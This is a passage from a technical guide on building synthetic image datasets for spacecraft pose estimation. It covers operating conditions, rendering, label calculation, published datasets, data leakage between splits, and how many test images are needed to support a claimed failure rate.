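### Writing down the operating conditions

An accuracy figure means little without the conditions in which it must hold. ECSS calls this set of conditions the operational design domain. It specifies a range for each numerical condition and a list of permitted values for others, such as the type of background. Engineers can then compare a dataset's images with the ranges and look for conditions the images don't cover.

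Mission requirements often start out much broader. Wolahan (2018) gives examples from ESA projects, some of them provisional. The e.Deorbit debris-removal mission was to capture its target in any lighting and navigate through eclipses. A separate servicing vehicle was to have a reliable pose estimate in any lighting when it was within 200 m of its target. Because a camera depends on sunlight, the project has to add a lamp, use another sensor in darkness, or restrict the approach to sunlit periods, and record the choice.

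The table below does this for a sample approach. It uses the 2 m target and 3,000-pixel focal length from the earlier illustration, with images of 1920 × 1200 pixels.

| Condition | Sample range | Can a renderer vary it? | Physical test needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 20 m to 1 m | Yes | Scale and focus of the real camera |
| Relative orientation | Docking axis within 15° of the line of sight, any roll | Yes | Selected views of a mock-up |
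| Sun angle | 30° to 120° from the docking axis, no eclipse | Yes | Glare from real materials, stray light in the lens |
| Earth in view | None, part or all of the background; cloud, land, sea | Yes | Hard to reproduce in a laboratory; flight images where available |
| Exposure | Half to twice the computed best value | Yes | Saturation, noise and automatic exposure |
| Target spin | 0 to 2° per second about any axis | Yes, if it models blur | Blur and timing with moving hardware |
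| Surface ageing | 50 to 100% of original reflectivity, several patterns of wrinkled insulation | Yes, for assumed values | Measurements of aged materials |
| Partial view | Whole target down to a patch of 0.64 × 0.40 m | Yes | Close focus and the servicer's own shadow |
| Camera condition | Stated ranges of temperature, sensor noise and radiation damage | Partly | Heat and radiation tests of the flight model |

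The ranges for exposure and reflectivity follow the perturbed test set that Gallet and colleagues rendered, which also varied blur, sensor noise and insulation texture. On that set, the 90% error measures of the keypoint poses rose from 7° to 10° and from 1.2 m to 2.1 m. Engineers need measurements of aged material to know how much darkening is realistic, because a renderer can darken a surface by any factor.

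Operating conditions also interact. If the target turns at 2° per second and the exposure lasts 20 milliseconds, a point 1 m from the spin axis can move 0.7 mm across the view during the exposure. That is about a tenth of a pixel at a range of 20 m but two pixels at 1 m, so testing spin only at long range would miss the blur. The team therefore has to sample combinations of conditions when it renders the images, with extra attention to the difficult ones.

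How often each condition occurs also matters. ECSS warns that performance can fall, even when every input stays within the tested range, if the system spends more time in conditions where it performs poorly.

### How a missing condition spreads

The two test runs by Rondao and colleagues illustrate the risk. The run that exceeded the 5% limit had a Sun elevation of 37°, measured from the direction of orbital motion, while the ten training runs covered 56° to 165°. The better run had an elevation of 146°, which also occurred in three of the training runs. They name both the lighting and the complex structure around the port as difficulties in the weaker run, and two runs are too few to separate those causes. But if the team had tested only at Sun angles from the training set, the results would not have included this combination of lighting and structure.

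Gallet and colleagues removed eclipses, views too close to the Sun and images with any keypoint outside the frame from their dataset. Their renderer also left out stray light and motion blur. A mission can justify some of these exclusions by timing the approach for sunlight and keeping the camera pointed away from the Sun. Partial views are harder to avoid because, in the sample approach, the 2 m target fills the height of the image at 5 m, and at 1 m the camera sees only the small patch given in the table.

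Suppose the team's list of operating conditions omits partial views, in which the image shows only part of the target. The renderer then produces none for training, and the test set has none either, so the test score stays high. The laboratory team works from the same list, so it photographs the whole mock-up, and the engineers tune the onboard checks on those images. A simulation of the full approach could expose the problem, but only if it continues inside 5 m and renders the cropped target correctly. More images from the same list would not help, so a reviewer has to compare the list with the mission plan and ask for a reason and an alternative safeguard for each condition missing from the list.

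## Generating synthetic images with ground truth

The rendering team uses the list of operating conditions to decide which images to make. Each image needs a 3D model of the target, a pose, light sources, a background and a camera model. Because the team sets all of these, it can calculate a label that is exact for the rendered scene. The label can still be wrong for the real spacecraft, for example if the 3D model has the wrong shape.

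### From a 3D model to an image

The 3D model of the spacecraft is a mesh of polygons. A mission may have the manufacturer's design files, but researchers often have to use public models. For URSO, an early set of rendered images, Proença and Gao (2019) took models of the Soyuz and Dragon spacecraft from online repositories (*Deep Learning for Spacecraft Pose Estimation from Photorealistic Rendering*). Velkei, Goldschmidt and Vass (2025) report that the Hubble Space Telescope model used for DLVS3-HST, a much larger set, has more than 3.5 million polygons and centimetre-level accuracy (*A Large-Scale, Physically-Based Synthetic Dataset for Satellite Pose Estimation*).

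Each surface also needs a material, which determines how much light it reflects in each direction. White paint scatters light widely, while polished metal reflects most of it close to a single direction, so it glints only when it is angled to reflect sunlight into the camera. Multi-layer insulation, the wrinkled foil that covers much of many satellites, is especially difficult to simulate. Gallet and colleagues imitate the wrinkles with a normal map, an image that changes the direction each point of a flat surface appears to face when the renderer calculates its brightness. This produces glints and takes little computation, but the surface stays flat, so the simulated folds don't cast shadows or change the target's outline.

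Next, the team places the target, the camera and the Sun. In *A Pipeline for Vision-Based On-Orbit Proximity Operations*, Schubert, Black and colleagues (2021) describe Starfish, a tool they built for the graphics program Blender. It has six settings: the target's position in the scene, its distance from the camera, its offset within the frame, its orientation, the orientation of the background, and the direction of the sunlight. Because the settings are separate, a tester can change one condition at a time, for example by moving the Sun while the target stays still.

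Sunlight arrives as nearly parallel rays and alone would leave the far side of the target black, but in low orbit the Earth also reflects a lot of light onto the target. Proença and Gao model this reflected light with a spotlight, and Armstrong, Drakontaidis and Lui (2022), in *Synthetic Data for Semantic Image Segmentation of Imagery of Unmanned Spacecraft*, use a flat light source. Velkei and colleagues render a 360° image of the surroundings and use it as a glowing dome around the telescope, so bright cloud gives more light than dark ocean. They say earlier simulators neglected such lighting, although the spotlight and the flat source are simpler versions of it.

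Half of the renderings in SPEED have a background taken from one of 72 weather-satellite photographs, which were shot over 12 hours. Sharma and D'Amico matched the sunlight on the target to the sunlight in the photograph, then cropped the photograph to the area the camera would see from an altitude of 700 km. That area is about 450 km wide and covers only around 400 pixels of the photograph, which are stretched to fill an image 1,920 pixels wide. The background is therefore blurrier than a real camera at that altitude would record.

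In *Generating Large-Scale Datasets for Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, Hematulin, Kamsing and colleagues (2025) instead choose a rendered background at random for each pose. Their published procedure has no step that matches the light on the target to the light on the Earth, so some images may show lighting combinations that cannot occur in orbit.

Finally, the camera model converts light into grey levels. Gallet and colleagues calculate the light in each spectral band, use the sensor's efficiency and the exposure time to convert it to electrons, and then convert the electrons to 8-bit values. They add blur, distortion and sensor noise along the way. For example, if a pixel saturates at 20,000 electrons, one grey level is about 78 electrons. A pixel holding 10,000 electrons varies randomly by about 100, the square root of 10,000, because light arrives as separate photons. If pixels also differ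 in sensitivity by 1%, as in Gallet and colleagues' nominal images, that causes a separate variation of 100 electrons. The combined variation is about 141 electrons, or 1.8 grey levels. A dark pixel holding 100 electrons varies by only about 0.13 grey levels.

SPEED's simpler camera model adds the same blur and noise to the whole image. Hematulin and colleagues report a noise variance of 0.0022, which is a standard deviation of about 12 grey levels if brightness runs from 0 to 1. In shadow, that is far noisier than the sensor in the example, and it could hide faint detail that a real camera would record.

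### Calculating the labels

Suppose a keypoint has the coordinates $X = (-0.40, -0.10, -0.30)$ m in the target's own axes. The target is turned by 90° about the camera's line of sight, which changes $(x, y, z)$ into $(-y, x, z)$, and its origin is at $t = (0.20, 0.20, 10.30)$ m. In the camera's axes, the keypoint is at

$$R X + t = (0.10, -0.40, -0.30) + (0.20, 0.20, 10.30) = (0.30, -0.20, 10.00).$$

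The $y$ axis points down, as is usual in computer vision, so the keypoint is 30 cm to the right of the camera's axis, 20 cm above it and 10 m ahead. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the image centre at (960, 600), its pixel position is

$$u = 960 + 1000 \times \frac{0.30}{10} = 990, \qquad v = 600 + 1000 \times \frac{-0.20}{10} = 580.$$

The software repeats this for every keypoint and saves the results with the pose.

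Many renderers also export a depth map, which gives the distance to the visible surface at each pixel. *GAP-GDRNet* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this map to invert the projection. At pixel (990, 580) with a depth of 10 m, the surface point is at $10 \times (0.03, -0.02, 1) = (0.30, -0.20, 10)$ m. Subtracting $t$ and undoing the rotation gives $(-0.40, -0.10, -0.30)$ again. The paper repeats this calculation for every visible pixel of the target to train a network that predicts which point of the target each pixel shows.

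The depth map also shows whether a keypoint is hidden. If the depth at (990, 580) is 9.60 m instead of 10 m, something 40 cm nearer to the camera is blocking the keypoint. The test needs a tolerance because depth maps have limited precision. DLVS3-HST stores depth as 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are 1.6 cm apart between 16 and 32 m.

Users also need to know whether depth is measured along the camera's axis, as in Xie and colleagues' formula, or along the ray to the point. For this keypoint the two differ by less than 1 cm, but in the corner of a square image with a 90° field of view, the distance along the ray is 73% longer.

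A mask marks the pixels that belong to the target or to each of its parts. Armstrong and colleagues make masks by copying the model, painting each part a different flat colour, removing the lights and shading, and rendering the copy from the same position as the original. Each pixel then has the colour of the part it shows. Their masks distinguish parts a servicer might aim for, such as the launch adapter, from parts it should avoid, such as thrusters.

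### Choosing poses, distances and lighting

A common choice is to make every orientation equally likely. Sharma and D'Amico draw three random numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ between 0 and 1 and calculate the quaternion

$$q = \left(\sqrt{1-a}\,\sin 2\pi b,\; \sqrt{1-a}\,\cos 2\pi b,\; \sqrt{a}\,\sin 2\pi c,\; \sqrt{a}\,\cos 2\pi c\right).$$

Hematulin and colleagues instead draw three turning angles, each from a uniform distribution. This makes some orientations more likely than others, because they crowd together as lines of longitude do at the poles. If all orientations are equally likely, a given axis of the target lies within 10° of a fixed line in 1.5% of images. With uniform angles, one of the axes does so in 11%. The set then has seven times as many of those views as a set with equally likely orientations, so they count for more in any average error.

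Sampling orientations uniformly suits a tumbling target but wastes images when the approach direction is known. In the previous section's sample approach, the docking axis stays within 15° of the line of sight. Only 1.7% of random orientations do, or about 256 of SPEED's 15,000 rendered images.

The alternative is to sample along trajectories, which Starfish does by interpolating between settings. A navigation filter needs such sequences for testing, and some sensors, such as event cameras, need them to produce any image because they respond to changes in brightness. *Towards Bridging the Space Domain Gap for Satellite Pose Estimation* (2022), which is about event cameras, used 10,000 frames of Hubble at 100 per second, or 100 seconds of movement under a single lighting arrangement. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the number of images overstates the variety. A servicer that strays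 from its planned path may also see views that no training trajectory included.

For docking, a mixture makes more sense than either extreme. Most training images could come from random poses inside the approach corridor, with a smaller share from all other directions in case the target turns unexpectedly. The team could render whole approaches for testing.

For the DLVS3-HST dataset, Velkei and colleagues followed Hubble's actual orbit and picked a random time in each five-minute interval of daylight. They rendered 100 images at each of these times, varying the positions of the telescope and the camera. The 640,000 images therefore come from 6,400 moments, and the positions of the Sun and Earth barely change within each group of 100.

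Whoever generates the images must also choose how the distances to the target are distributed. Sharma and D'Amico drew distances from a normal distribution with a mean of 3 m and a standard deviation of 10 m, then rejected values below 3 m or above 50 m. As a result, about half of the images are within 10 m and only 9% are beyond 20 m. They cite this imbalance as one reason their network was less accurate at long range.

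Gallet and colleagues draw distances uniformly, but they exclude partial views, which removes more of the close images than the distant ones. Even without that exclusion, uniform sampling of an approach from 20 m to 1 m would put about 5% of the images in the last metre, where the tolerance is tightest. Giving each halving of the distance the same number of images would raise that share to 23%.

Balancing each condition separately does not balance their combinations. Gallet and colleagues discard scenes in which the target has no visible sunlit face, which removes certain pairs of Sun angle and orientation. A team should therefore plot the distributions of individual conditions and of pairs of conditions after all filters have run.

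### Rendering cost and realism

Game engines simplify the behaviour of light to draw many images per second. A ray tracer follows the paths of light between surfaces, which gives more accurate reflections and shadows but takes longer. Schubert and colleagues needed about 8 seconds per 1024 × 1024-pixel image on one rented graphics processor, so they could make 10,000 images in less than a day for just over $25. At the same rate, 640,000 images would take 59 days on one processor and cost about $1,600. Renting more processors would shorten the wait.

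Proença and Gao cite an objection that game engines are designed for human vision and lack the photometric accuracy of real sensors. They reply that Unreal Engine, which they used, has been gaining physically based materials and cameras. The objection matters for effects that depend on absolute brightness, such as the point at which glare saturates the sensor. But a ray tracer with guessed material properties will get the glare wrong too, so the choice of renderer matters less if nobody has measured the materials. Velkei and colleagues render the Earth with Unreal Engine and the telescope with a ray tracer.

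The team also has to decide whether to render one best guess of the target's appearance or many versions. If every training image has the same pattern of wrinkles in the foil, the network can learn to use that pattern, which the real target won't share. Randomising the appearance is meant to make the network rely on features that stay the same, such as body shape. In DLVS3-HST, every image has a different pattern of wrinkles and slightly different material properties, within plausible limits. Schubert and colleagues also place the target in front of randomly chosen photographs unrelated to space.

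Randomisation makes the network's task harder, and the range of variation may still not include the real target. Velkei and colleagues accept that some of their images will not look like real photographs. They call the expected benefit a working hypothesis and leave its validation to future studies. Developers can also alter finished images during training. This takes less computation than rendering new ones, but it can't move a shadow to where a different Sun angle would put it.

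### How the published datasets differ

The table compares five widely cited or recent datasets.

| Dataset | Renderer | Images | How the scenes were chosen | Labels and extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED (2019) | OpenGL, with real Earth photographs | 15,000 rendered and 300 laboratory images of Tango | Uniform orientations, 3 to 50 m, mostly close | Pose |
| URSO (2019) | Unreal Engine 4 | Three sets of 5,000, two of Soyuz and one of Dragon | Random poses on the day side of the Earth, 10 to 20 m or 10 to 40 m | Pose |
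| SPARK (2021) | Unity | Colour and depth images of 11 classes of object | Many targets under varied lighting | Object class |
| IRT Saint Exupéry (2024) | Ray tracer with a full sensor model | 120,000 of Sentinel-3 | Balanced orientations and distances, over a year in a fictional orbit | Pose, masks, distance maps, positions of celestial bodies |
| DLVS3-HST (2025) | Unreal Engine 5 and a ray tracer | 640,000 of Hubble | Random variations along Hubble's real orbit, typically 15 to 30 m | Pose, 37 keypoints, masks, depth, surface directions |

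SPARK has a wide range of targets, but it was originally designed for object recognition. For docking with a known target, images of ten other spacecraft are of limited use. *SPE3R* covers even more targets, with 1,000 images of each of 64 spacecraft, and is intended for reconstructing a target's shape as well as estimating its pose.

The datasets also differ in difficulty, so scores on different datasets are not comparable. Proença and Gao trained the same network design on three sets and found average rotation errors of 4.0° on SPEED, 7.7° on the harder Soyuz set and 13.9° on Dragon. They attribute the Dragon result to the spacecraft looking similar from different directions.

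The IRT Saint Exupéry set has the most detailed sensor model of the five and is the easiest to relate to written operating conditions, since Gallet and colleagues list the range of each varied parameter. However, its training images all have the same insulation texture and material properties. DLVS3-HST has far more variety in materials, but it assumes an ideal camera without lens distortion. Its 90° field of view also limits detail, because one pixel covers 2.9 cm at 15 m, compared with 0.5 cm for the SPEED camera. Its first release treats Hubble as a rigid object, with solar panels and antennas in fixed positions.

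Velkei and colleagues provide the raw images in a format that preserves the full range of brightness, and they advise users who know their camera to write their own code to add noise and blur. This makes the set more useful for a particular mission than the finished images alone would be. Engineers can inspect the 10,000 images in the European Space Agency's *DLVS3-HST Sample Dataset* before requesting the full 3.2-terabyte set.

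### When exact labels mislead

A wrong 3D model is difficult to detect because the image and the label contain the same error. Suppose the model places an antenna tip 3 cm from its true position. The label still matches the tip in every rendered image, so the network trains and scores well on rendered images. In orbit, the network may find the real tip, but PnP then pairs its pixel position with the wrong 3D coordinates. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the 3 cm error can reach 3 pixels in the image at 10 m and 30 pixels at 1 m.

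An error in the model's overall size causes a proportional error in the estimated distance, because a small, near target and a large, distant one can produce the same image in a single camera. A model that is 2% too large makes every distance estimate 2% too long, twice the 1% allowed by the stricter error budget.

Outsiders often cannot check the spacecraft model. *Enabling Robust, Real-Time Verification of Vision-Based Navigation through View Synthesis* (2025) notes that the Tango model behind SPEED+, the successor to SPEED, was not public, and therefore reconstructs a coarse version from the labelled images.

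Software packages also define their axes differently. If the exporting program measures $y$ upwards and the training code assumes it points down, the keypoint from the earlier example moves from (990, 580) to (990, 620). The order of quaternion components varies too. Sharma and D'Amico put the scalar part first, while the URSO files put it last. The quaternion (1, 0, 0, 0) means no rotation if the scalar comes first, but a half-turn about the $x$ axis if it comes last.

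Reading quaternion labels in the wrong component order can go unnoticed in testing. The usual rotation error depends only on the inner product of the true and estimated quaternions, which doesn't change when the components of both are reordered in the same way. A network that outputs the pose directly could therefore learn the misread labels, score normally against test labels misread the same way, and send wrong orientations to the navigation filter. Drawing the labelled keypoints over a few dozen images would reveal the error.

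Mismatched camera details are another risk. Proença and Gao's paper gives the URSO image size as 1080 × 960 pixels, but the data record, *URSO* (2019), gives 1280 × 960 and a focal length of 640 pixels. Someone who calculated the focal length from the paper's width and 90° field of view would get 540 pixels, which would make every distance estimated from the actual images about 16% too short.

The projection formula gives a pixel position for every keypoint, including those hidden from the camera. Training on hidden keypoints gives PnP more points, since a network can often infer a hidden corner from the rest of the shape. But it also trains the network to produce a sharp peak where the image contains no direct evidence, which makes the sharpness of the peak a less reliable indicator of uncertainty. Velkei and colleagues list pixel positions for all 37 keypoints in their metadata but no visibility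 flags, so users would have to test visibility with the depth map. Xie and colleagues remove hidden surfaces from their labels.

Training images can also have correct labels but lack something that will appear in flight. Schubert and colleagues found this with Seeker, a small NASA inspection spacecraft whose network drew a box around the Cygnus cargo vehicle. The network had trained on real images and Unreal Engine renderings. Flight images often contained severe blur and bloom (the glow that spreads around very bright areas), which the training images did not represent well. The network was right on 93% of validation images but only 52% of the 210 flight images.

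Schubert and colleagues then trained a second network of the same type on the same real images plus 1,300 Blender renderings with lens flare, bloom and blur. It was right on 75% of the flight images, while its result on the validation set hardly changed, at 92%. The added effects probably caused much of the improvement, but the new renderings also had different lighting and backgrounds, so the test doesn't isolate the cause. They had also chosen the effects after seeing what went wrong in that flight, so the 75% is an optimistic estimate for the next mission.

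The result is weak evidence for ray tracing itself, because bloom and blur arise in the camera and Schubert and colleagues added them after rendering. A game engine can add such effects too, as Unreal Engine did with bloom and lens flare in URSO.

### Checking the renderer against photographs

Engineers validate a renderer by comparing its images with photographs of the same target. The simplest comparison uses histograms, which count how many pixels have each brightness. *Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge* (2019) compares the histogram of a SPEED rendering with those of a flight image of Tango and an image from an earlier renderer. A histogram can reveal the wrong exposure or too little contrast, but it doesn't record where the pixels are. Flipping an image leaves its histogram unchanged, and deleting a thin antenna would barely alter it.

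A more informative test pairs each photograph with a rendering of the same pose under the same light. Engineers photograph a mock-up with a calibrated camera, measure its pose with a separate tracking system, and reproduce the scene in the renderer. They can then compare each edge's position, each material's brightness, and how noise changes with brightness. Hematulin and colleagues describe a related study by Price and colleagues, who photographed physical models of small satellites, compared the colour values with those in rendered images, and added physical and sensor noise to reduce the difference.

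Error in the measured pose limits how precise this comparison can be. If the whole error is sideways, the position threshold that Park and D'Amico apply to laboratory images, 0.00217 of the distance, corresponds to about 2 pixels at a focal length of 1,000 pixels and more than 6 pixels for the SPEED camera. Engineers cannot attribute a smaller mismatch between edges to the renderer, because an error in the reference pose could also cause it.

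Laboratory light is also an imperfect substitute for sunlight. Gallet and colleagues note that sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,400 watts per square metre from almost a point source, which a lamp can imitate only if it is small or far away. If one end of a mock-up is 5 m from a lamp and the other is 6 m away, the far end receives about 31% less light, whereas the Sun would light both equally. Lenses can make the rays parallel, but this works better for small targets. Air also scatters some of the light, and sensors are often noisier in orbit than on the ground. Gallet and colleagues still consider laboratory tests useful for showing that the simulator calculates brightness correctly. To do this, engineers can model the lamp's uneven light and check whether the renderer reproduces the laboratory photograph.

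Flight photographs avoid the lamp problem but often have unusual lighting. Thousands of photographs of Hubble exist, but astronauts took many of them during servicing missions and tried to keep the lighting even. According to Velkei and colleagues, the Space Shuttle usually blocked direct sunlight and reflected soft light from the Earth onto the telescope. A renderer that closely matches those photographs could still inaccurately render the glare and hard shadows that a servicer would encounter in direct sunlight.

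The photographs also have to show the spacecraft that the team modelled. Armstrong and colleagues used three photographs from orbit to test a network that labels the parts of a spacecraft. It scored between 0.21 and 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, compared with 0.87 on rendered images. But none of the three spacecraft was in the training set, and the same network scored only 0.23 on renderings of another unfamiliar spacecraft. The low scores on the photographs could come entirely from the unfamiliar shapes, so they give almost no information about the quality of the rendering.

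## Dividing the images and scoring the estimator

Before training begins, the team divides its images into sets. The network learns its weights from the training set. The team uses the validation set to choose the other settings, such as the size of the network, the learning rate and when to stop training. If the team needs error bounds or a threshold for rejecting estimates, it sets them using a calibration set. The test set provides the final score, and ECSS advises using it only once, to evaluate the best candidate.

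The validation score of the chosen network usually overestimates its accuracy. If a team compares 20 equally accurate networks, their validation scores will still differ by chance, and the team will pick the network with the luckiest score. A test set that played no part in the choice removes this bias, but only the first time it is used. If the team sees the test score, changes a setting and tests again, the test set has become a second validation set.

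ECSS mentions common divisions of 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for test when a project has fewer than about 10,000 samples, and 98%, 1% and 1% when it has more than a million. For a safety claim, the number of test images needed depends on the failure rate the team wants to demonstrate, so percentages are a poor guide. For small datasets, ECSS also allows cross-validation, in which the team divides the images into, say, five parts and trains five times, each time testing on the part it left out. This measures how well the training procedure works, but it doesn't score the network that flies, which would probably be a sixth one trained on all the images.

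### How information leaks between the sets

Leakage occurs when information about the test images reaches the network or its developers before the test, so the score overstates the accuracy on new images. It happens easily with video because neighbouring frames are very similar. If a team assigns 80% of the frames to training at random, 96% of the test frames have a training frame directly before or after them, so a network that had merely memorised its training frames would score well.

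Sets of separate images can have the same problem. A random split of DLVS3-HST puts images from practically every rendered moment of Hubble's orbit in both the training and test sets. In SPEED, each photograph of the Earth is the background for roughly 104 renderings, so a random split can't test whether an unfamiliar cloud pattern would cause the network to make errors.

Altered copies of an image also have to stay on the same side of the split. *From Sim to 6DOF* (2026), which estimates the poses of satellites photographed by ground-based telescopes, divides its 110,000 combinations of pose and lighting before making three degraded copies of each of the 88,000 training scenes. Copying before splitting would have put copies of most test scenes in the training set.

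Matched pairs of synthetic and laboratory images can cause a similar leak. *Adaptive Neural Network-based Unscented Kalman Filter for Robust Pose Tracking* (2022) introduces SHIRT, a dataset that contains a rendered and a photographed version of each trajectory, with the same poses and matching light. These pairs are ideal for comparing a renderer with photographs. But if a team trains on the rendered version and tests on the photographs, the network will already have trained on every test pose under the same light.

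Image processing can reveal the label to the network. In *SPEED+*, Park, Märtens and colleagues (2021) describe replacing the laboratory background in many of their photographs by cutting round the mock-up with a silhouette calculated from the true pose. A slightly misplaced silhouette left a gap along the mock-up's edge, which a network could have used as a clue to the pose. They discarded any image with a visible misalignment at more than one edge. Where glare hid the mock-up's outline, they used a different method, because an exact cut would have revealed it.

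### Random splits and held-out conditions

A random split helps find programming errors and check whether the network has only memorised its training images. To measure how the network performs under a new condition, the team has to keep every image of that condition out of training.

| Held out of training | What the test measures | What the two sets still share |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen images | Accuracy on new images of familiar scenes | Lighting, trajectories, renderer, 3D model |
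| A range of Sun directions | Accuracy under light from unfamiliar angles | Materials, renderer, 3D model |
| A range of distances | How quickly accuracy falls outside the trained range | Materials, renderer, 3D model |
| Whole trajectories | Accuracy on a new approach | Renderer, 3D model, often the lighting |
| One rendering program | Dependence on one program's light and camera | Usually the 3D model |
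| All laboratory images | Accuracy on a physical mock-up | The target's intended shape, sometimes the backgrounds |

The flight network should train on every condition it will meet, which conflicts with holding out a condition for testing. If the team later retrains with the held-out images, the earlier score will have been measured on a different network. With synthetic images, the team can avoid much of this conflict by rendering more test scenes, such as approaches with new starting points and Sun directions that fall between those in training. The team then needs to hold out a condition only to learn how the network performs outside the stated operating conditions.

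Non-overlapping training and test splits of a trajectory share no images, but neighbouring images can still end up on opposite sides unless the data are divided by whole sequence. *Domain Adaptive Object Detection for Space Applications with Real-Time Constraints* (2025) uses four real sequences from SPARK, each with 340 to 681 consecutive images, and reports non-overlapping splits for training and test. *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations* (2026) separates its data more clearly. It trains on images of a slow approach to a tumbling target under diffuse light, then tests on laboratory images from SPEED+ with independently chosen poses. Some of the test images imitate direct sunlight, so the test also covers lighting absent from the training images.

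### SPEED+ and its missing validation set

SPEED+ contains 59,960 synthetic images of Tango, which Park and colleagues split into 47,966 for training and 11,994 for validation. The test images are photographs of a mock-up. The 6,740 "lightbox" images were taken under diffuse lamps that imitate light from the Earth, and the 2,791 "sunlamp" images under a lamp that imitates direct sunlight.

The synthetic poses cover the range of poses in the laboratory images, so the dataset is good for measuring the effect of a change in appearance without the added effect of unfamiliar distances. However, all the distances are between about 2 and 10 m, so SPEED+ cannot provide evidence for the first half of the sample approach from 20 m to 1 m, or for its last metre. Many lightbox images also have stars or weather-satellite photographs inserted behind the mock-up, much like the synthetic images, so they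 don't test the estimator on a truly new background.

Park and colleagues also removed some difficult images, keeping 2,791 of the 3,000 they took under the sun lamp. They rejected an image if glare prevented a person from estimating even a rough pose, or if processing failed to remove a reflection from the robot arm. These exclusions are reasonable for a competition, but a servicer in orbit can't exclude difficult images. If an estimator failed on 6 of the 2,791 images and would also have failed on all 209 rejected ones, its failure rate over the original 3,000 would be 7.2% instead of 0.2%. The true rate lies between these figures, since some rejected images may have been readable.

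SPEED+ has no laboratory images for validation. A team choosing settings for real photographs must therefore use either synthetic images, which may favour different settings, or the test set. Published work often blurs the distinction between validation and test images. *Domain Generalization for In-Orbit 6D Pose Estimation* (2024) says the two laboratory sets are used only for validation, but its overview of the dataset labels them as test images.

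The 2021 competition gave some protection. *Spacecraft Pose Estimation Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) explains that the organisers withheld the test labels and scored teams' estimates on a server. But the public leaderboard showed a team's new result only if it improved on the previous one. A team could therefore still use the scores to guide its next attempt, and the published table recorded the best of several tries.

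Developers can also use test images without their labels. *Robust Multi-Task Learning and Online Refinement for Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2022) trains a network on synthetic images and then refines it on the unlabelled lightbox or sunlamp images. The paper justifies this by arguing that a servicer could do the same on arrival, once it has its own images of the target. This fairly describes one possible mission, but refinement in orbit would change the weights after the verification tests, and a mission that flies with frozen weights could not use it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a real servicer typically has no images of the target until the rendezvous, and say they relaxed this constraint to encourage participation.

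Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) make a similar choice when they calibrate error bounds in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*. They take the labelled calibration images from the synthetic validation set and keep all the laboratory images for testing. However, they alter the calibration images with software that has learned the look of the unlabelled test images, and they call this a favourable setting.

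Church and Nikolian acknowledge that they followed earlier work in using the lightbox and sunlamp test sets to compare settings. To measure the resulting bias, they used only the even-numbered images to choose the settings for running the trained network, such as whether to average its output over rotated copies of the image. On the odd-numbered images, the selected configuration had mean rotation errors of 1.22° for lightbox and 1.52° for sunlamp. Comparable networks had errors of 1.19° to 1.20° and 1.49° to 1.79° on the full sets, so choosing these settings on the test images had no obvious effect.

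The check is only partial, because Church and Nikolian had already compared network designs and training recipes on all the laboratory images, including the odd-numbered ones. Both halves also show the same mock-up under the same lamps. Small biases would be hard to detect in any case, because a single 180° error among the roughly 1,395 odd-numbered sunlamp images adds 0.13° to the mean. An even-odd split works here because the poses in SPEED+ are random. It would be a bad choice for video frames, because every test frame would fall between two frames the team had tuned on.

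A project that photographs its own mock-up can avoid these problems by setting aside some images for validation from the start. *Domain Adaptive Object Detection* shows this is possible even with SPEED+. It reserves 6,200 lightbox and 2,200 sunlamp images for testing and draws its laboratory training images, at most 500 per set, from the remainder. A flight project would do better to separate the sets by lamp position as well, and to have someone outside the development team keep the test labels.

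### Testing with a second renderer

Before building a mock-up, the team can test the network on images rendered with an independent program. This checks whether the network depends on details specific to one rendering program, such as how it draws shadow edges.

*From Sim to 6DOF*, a July 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, does this for satellites seen from the ground at ranges of about 1,000 km. It trains the network on Blender images and tests it on images from DIRSIG, a physics-based renderer, with a separate program simulating the telescope and the turbulent air. Unlike the Blender scenes, the DIRSIG scenes include light from the Earth and Moon, reflections between surfaces, and the Sun's real width, which softens the edges of shadows.

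The more detailed images take over 10 seconds each to generate. At 10 seconds each, 2,000 test images would take less than six hours, but 110,000 training scenes would take almost 13 days. It therefore makes sense to use the fast program for training and the slow one for testing.

For ARGOS, a satellite whose opposite sides look nearly identical, the mean rotation error was 66.6° on DIRSIG images and 17.2° on Blender images with the same simulated blur. Only the renderer differed, so testing on Blender images alone would have missed most of the error.

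Much of the difference arose because the network confused the two sides. If errors near 180° count as small, the means become 11.6° and 6.3°. Assuming this adjustment replaces each error $e$ above 90° with $180° - e$, the network confused the sides in roughly a third of the DIRSIG images and about one in fifteen Blender images. A small change in rendering therefore made a rare, large error common. This matters for docking because many satellites are also nearly symmetric.

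The study also provides some evidence that performance on DIRSIG images predicts performance on real ones. For Seasat, the less symmetric satellite, the mean rotation error was 8.4° on simulated images with moderate turbulence and 5° on 137 real photographs labelled by hand. But the simulated error depends heavily on the assumed turbulence, ranging from 115° in the worst conditions to about 6° in the best. The agreement therefore reflects the choice of atmosphere as much as the renderer. A docking camera doesn't look through air, but the differences in reflected light and shadows would still apply.

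An independent test set can also help the team decide which improvements to the training images are worth making. With a 100-triangle 3D model of Seasat, the mean error across a range of turbulence was 77.8°. It fell to 46.5° with about 34,000 triangles, and to 42.4° when the training images also had randomly varied materials. Once the team has used the test set to make such decisions, it needs new images for the final test. The test also won't reveal an error in the 3D model if both programs load the same model.

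### How many test images are enough

Suppose the true failure rate is $p$ and the team tests $n$ independent images. The probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the team needs enough images that a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce a perfect result at most 5% of the time:

$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

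Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives the approximate number of images needed if no failures occur. If one failure occurs, the team needs about 4,740 images in total to support the same claim, provided it decided before testing to allow one failure. Adding images after each failure until the result looks good would make the 95% figure false.

The sample requirement given earlier allowed fewer than 1 orientation flip in 100,000 images marked valid. Demonstrating this by testing alone takes about 300,000 independent images with no flips, more than 30 times the number of laboratory images in SPEED+. A renderer can produce that many, but the result would apply only to rendered images. Even if the estimator made no flips on all 9,531 laboratory images, the test would support a claim of no better than about 1 flip in 3,200 images.

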